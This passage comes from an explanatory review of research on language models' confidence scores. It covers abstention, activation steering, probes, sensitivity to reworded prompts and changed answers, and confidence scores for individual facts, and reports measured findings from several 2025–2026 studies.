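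4. The researchers told the model to abstain below a given level of confidence, and varied that level from 0% to 100%.

In the second phase, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its option probability from the first phase predicted whether it would abstain far better than question difficulty did. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

In the third phase, the researchers compared Gemma's average activations on 25 questions where an answer had a large lead over abstaining with those on 25 where the lead was small. The difference gave a direction, which they added to or subtracted from the activations on 500 other questions, a method called *activation steering*. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of these questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. About two thirds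 of the effect came from probability moving between abstaining and the answers, and about a quarter from a change in how readily Gemma abstained at a given confidence.

This is good evidence that something like confidence causes the behaviour. But the researchers picked the 50 questions by the lead over abstaining, so the direction may also include a general willingness to answer.

The last phase showed that models don't apply a stated threshold literally. GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was 80% and the stated threshold was only 46%.

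Written confidence and option probability correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4. In all four models, each helped predict when the model would abstain, even after the analysis controlled for the other. Written confidence therefore appears to carry some information about what drives the model's behaviour, although it was worse than option probability at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Where a written score comes from

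A model might assess its answer only when it reaches the request for a score, or it might do so as it finishes the answer and retrieve the result later. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found evidence for retrieval. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions, with short answers and no written reasoning.

The key position was the line break right after the answer. When the researchers copied the activations at that position from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the model wrote a lower confidence score, although the question and answer stayed the same. Copying in the other direction raised the score. Blocking information from the line break to the position where the model writes its score changed about 21% of the scores, while blocking information from the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a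 control did.

The stored assessment recorded more than how probable the answer's tokens were. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in written confidence, while the activations after the answer explained 38%. Altering the activations from which the model generates its answer also didn't change the written confidence.

These results only partly support faithfulness, because the score reflects a real assessment inside the model, but of the finished answer rather than the process that produced it. A confidence of 85% in 1980 would therefore mean roughly that the model rates 1980 as a good answer, which may not be why it wrote 1980. The interventions had only partial effects, so other processes in the model probably affect the score too.

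When a model works out its confidence may depend on the kind of question. In the multiple-choice experiment, Kumaran and colleagues could predict part of Gemma's written confidence from its activations just before it answered, but hardly any of it from activations before the options appeared. Gemma had already processed the options by the time it answered, so it could have begun to assess them.

Both studies asked for one score for one answer. When a model scores a list of answers, other factors may influence the scores. For example, Qwen3-4B reduced several scores from 0.05 to 0.02 so that its list would sum to 1, and nothing suggests that it had reassessed those options.

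### Information that the written score leaves out

Researchers can look for unused information with a *probe*, a small program that learns to predict something from a model's activations. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained two kinds of probe on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One kind predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly, and the other predicted the confidence the model would write.

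In Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with the share of 50 sampled answers that were right. But the two probes used nearly perpendicular directions in the activations. Their cosine similarity stayed below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. This doesn't prove that the two signals are independent, because activations along perpendicular directions can still rise and fall together from question to question.

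Miao and Ungar also compared the activations associated with high and low confidence to those associated with high and low accuracy. The similarity reached +0.26 when the model rated its confidence without solving the problem, but fell as low as −0.63 when it solved the problem and rated itself in the same reply. They therefore separated the two tasks. Their system reads the accuracy signal, then uses a separate run to steer the written confidence to match it. This improved calibration by a factor of four to seven.

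How much a written score leaves out varies between models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested Gemma 3 4B, a small model, on 1,000 trivia questions. The model wrote a confidence near the maximum 97.7% of the time, and its written scores had an AUROC of 0.554, while a probe reached 0.805. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a forecasting model's written probabilities had almost the same AUROC as a probe, about 0.76, but their ECE was 0.093, compared with 0.044 for the probe. Gemma's written scores ranked its answers badly, whereas the forecaster's were mainly too high or too low, which recalibration might correct.

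A probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information it reads. Kumaran and colleagues could read confidence from positions where changing the activations had no effect on the score. Probes also learn from examples labelled right or wrong, an advantage the written score doesn't have.

Training can make written confidence more predictive of correctness without making it more faithful to the model's own uncertainty. Cacioli trained Gemma to write a confidence based on how many of ten sampled answers were right, so the model learned to imitate a statistic calculated outside it. AUROC rose to 0.774, but the model then wrote almost only 5% or 95%, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. This result came from an exploratory follow-up. The earlier, preregistered version left out questions whose most frequent answer was wrong, and it failed, with an AUROC of 0.509, because the model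 saw almost no examples of low confidence.

### Does the score move when the answer changes?

Researchers can also test written scores without looking inside the model. A good score should stay about the same when only the wording changes, but may change when the answer's meaning does. In January 2026, Xia and colleagues tested ten scoring methods for both properties on 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. They reworded the instructions in ten ways and separately sampled ten answers to each question.

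Their *sensitivity* measure compares two average gaps between scores:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl|D_i^{\text{different}} - D_i^{\text{same}}\bigr|$$

For question $i$, $D_i^{\text{same}}$ is the average gap in score among answers with the most common meaning, and $D_i^{\text{different}}$ is the average gap in score between those answers and the ones with the rarest meaning. If a model always gives 1980 a score of 0.8 and 1982 a score of 0.5, sensitivity is 0.3. The two stability columns below equal 1 when scores don't vary. The figures are averages over the models on PopQA.

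| Score | AUROC | Stability under reworded prompts | Stability for answers with the same meaning | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written confidence | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| P(True) | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Probe at the end of the answer | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.82 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

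Written confidence was very stable, but mainly because it hardly varied. The probe at the end of the question, a version of P(IK), had a higher AUROC than P(True), but it never uses the answer, so it has the same weakness as the simulated score that ignores answers. P(True) and the token probabilities are more promising for choosing between 1980 and 1982 because they vary more with the answer.

Low sensitivity can be appropriate, since two wrong years both deserve a score near zero. The measure also ignores whether the score moved in the right direction, so high sensitivity isn't always good. Xia and colleagues scored each answer separately, so their results don't show how scores within one list behave.

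Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, changed the reasoning as well as the answer. They tested Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that reads images, before and after training with the method from *VL-Calibration* (2026), which rewards accurate confidence. They replaced the model's description of the image, its reasoning or its answer, and counted how often its distribution of confidence scores hardly changed:

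| Part replaced | Before calibration training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Image description | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

The training made the scores less responsive to all three parts. A larger model trained in the same way had a low ECE of 0.081, but its average confidence was higher when the researchers hid its reasoning from it than when it could use that reasoning. Evidently, a model can be well calibrated even when its scores depend little on the reasoning behind its answers.

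Yang and colleagues also looked for expressions of doubt in the reasoning, such as "wait" or "let me recheck", and found no systematic fall in confidence after them. This is weaker evidence, since confidence could reasonably rise after a model corrects a mistake. However, Taubenfeld and colleagues' raters found more flaws in low-confidence reasoning, so some scores do reflect its quality.

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (August 2026) found in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* that confidence can change while the answer stays the same.

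### Scores for parts of the reasoning

A model can also score the individual facts behind one answer instead of scoring several rival answers. In *Fine-grained Confidence Estimation for Spurious Correctness Detection in Large Language Models*, Ishii, Inoue and colleagues (2025) had models write each fact as a *triplet* of subject, relation and object, with its own confidence score.

One of their questions is whether Akira Kurosawa or Quentin Tarantino won an Academy Award first. A model may correctly answer Kurosawa but give the wrong year for his award. In their illustration, the answer has a confidence of 0.8, the fact about Tarantino 0.9 and the fact about Kurosawa 0.3. The low score for the Kurosawa fact points the reader to the error, which a list of alternative directors wouldn't do.

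They tested this on 1,000 Japanese questions that each require two or three facts. The table shows the ECE for the facts:

| Score | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 4 Maverick | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One written score for all the facts | 0.295 | 0.285 | 0.516 |
| A written score for each fact | 0.297 | 0.316 | 0.508 |
| Each fact's share of ten samples | 0.172 | 0.190 | 0.107 |

Writing a separate score for each fact barely changed calibration by itself. The improvement came from sampling.

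Scoring each fact separately was more useful for finding right answers that rested on a wrong fact. Ishii and colleagues used the lowest score among an answer's facts, because one false fact is enough to spoil the reasoning. When the scores were shares of samples, the lowest score detected these answers with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.84, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for the confidence in the answer. Scoring the facts also made the confidence in the answer better calibrated for two models, including Llama 4 Maverick, whose ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.24. For Phi-4, ECE rose from 0.14 to 0.16.

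Some false facts still got full confidence because they appeared in every sample. The researchers examined 90 of them. In 49%, the model gave a number close to the right one, such as 1873 instead of 1871, and in 38% it confused similar names. These scores may therefore miss an error like a birth year that is off by two.

*VL-Calibration* divides confidence differently, with one score $c_{\text{vis}}$ for what the model sees in an image and another $c_{\text{reas}}$ for its reasoning. It combines them with a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower score:

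$$c = \frac{2\,c_{\text{vis}}\,c_{\text{reas}}}{c_{\text{vis}} + c_{\text{reas}}}$$

Scores of 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.45, whereas their ordinary average is 0.6. However, a label on a score doesn't guarantee that the score depends on the part it names. A reader would naturally take the 0.3 as a judgment of the reasoning, but Yang and colleagues found this method's trained model very unresponsive to changes in its image descriptions and reasoning. Similarly, a fact written beside an answer may be true and have a high score but have played no role in producing the answer.

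### Do readers benefit?

The studies in this section measure models. They don't test whether readers who see 1980 at 0.5 and 1982 at 0.45 make better decisions than readers who see only 1980 at 0.5.

A list could plausibly save time by showing which year to check next, but it could also draw attention away from years that aren't on it. Similarly, physicians in a study by Redelmeier and colleagues gave too little probability to diagnoses not named on their list.

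A useful experiment would give different groups the same answers with no score, one score or a scored list, and let everyone look things up. It would measure how often each group reaches the right answer and how long that takes. It should include questions whose right answer is missing from the list, since a convincing runner-up could do the most harm on those questions.
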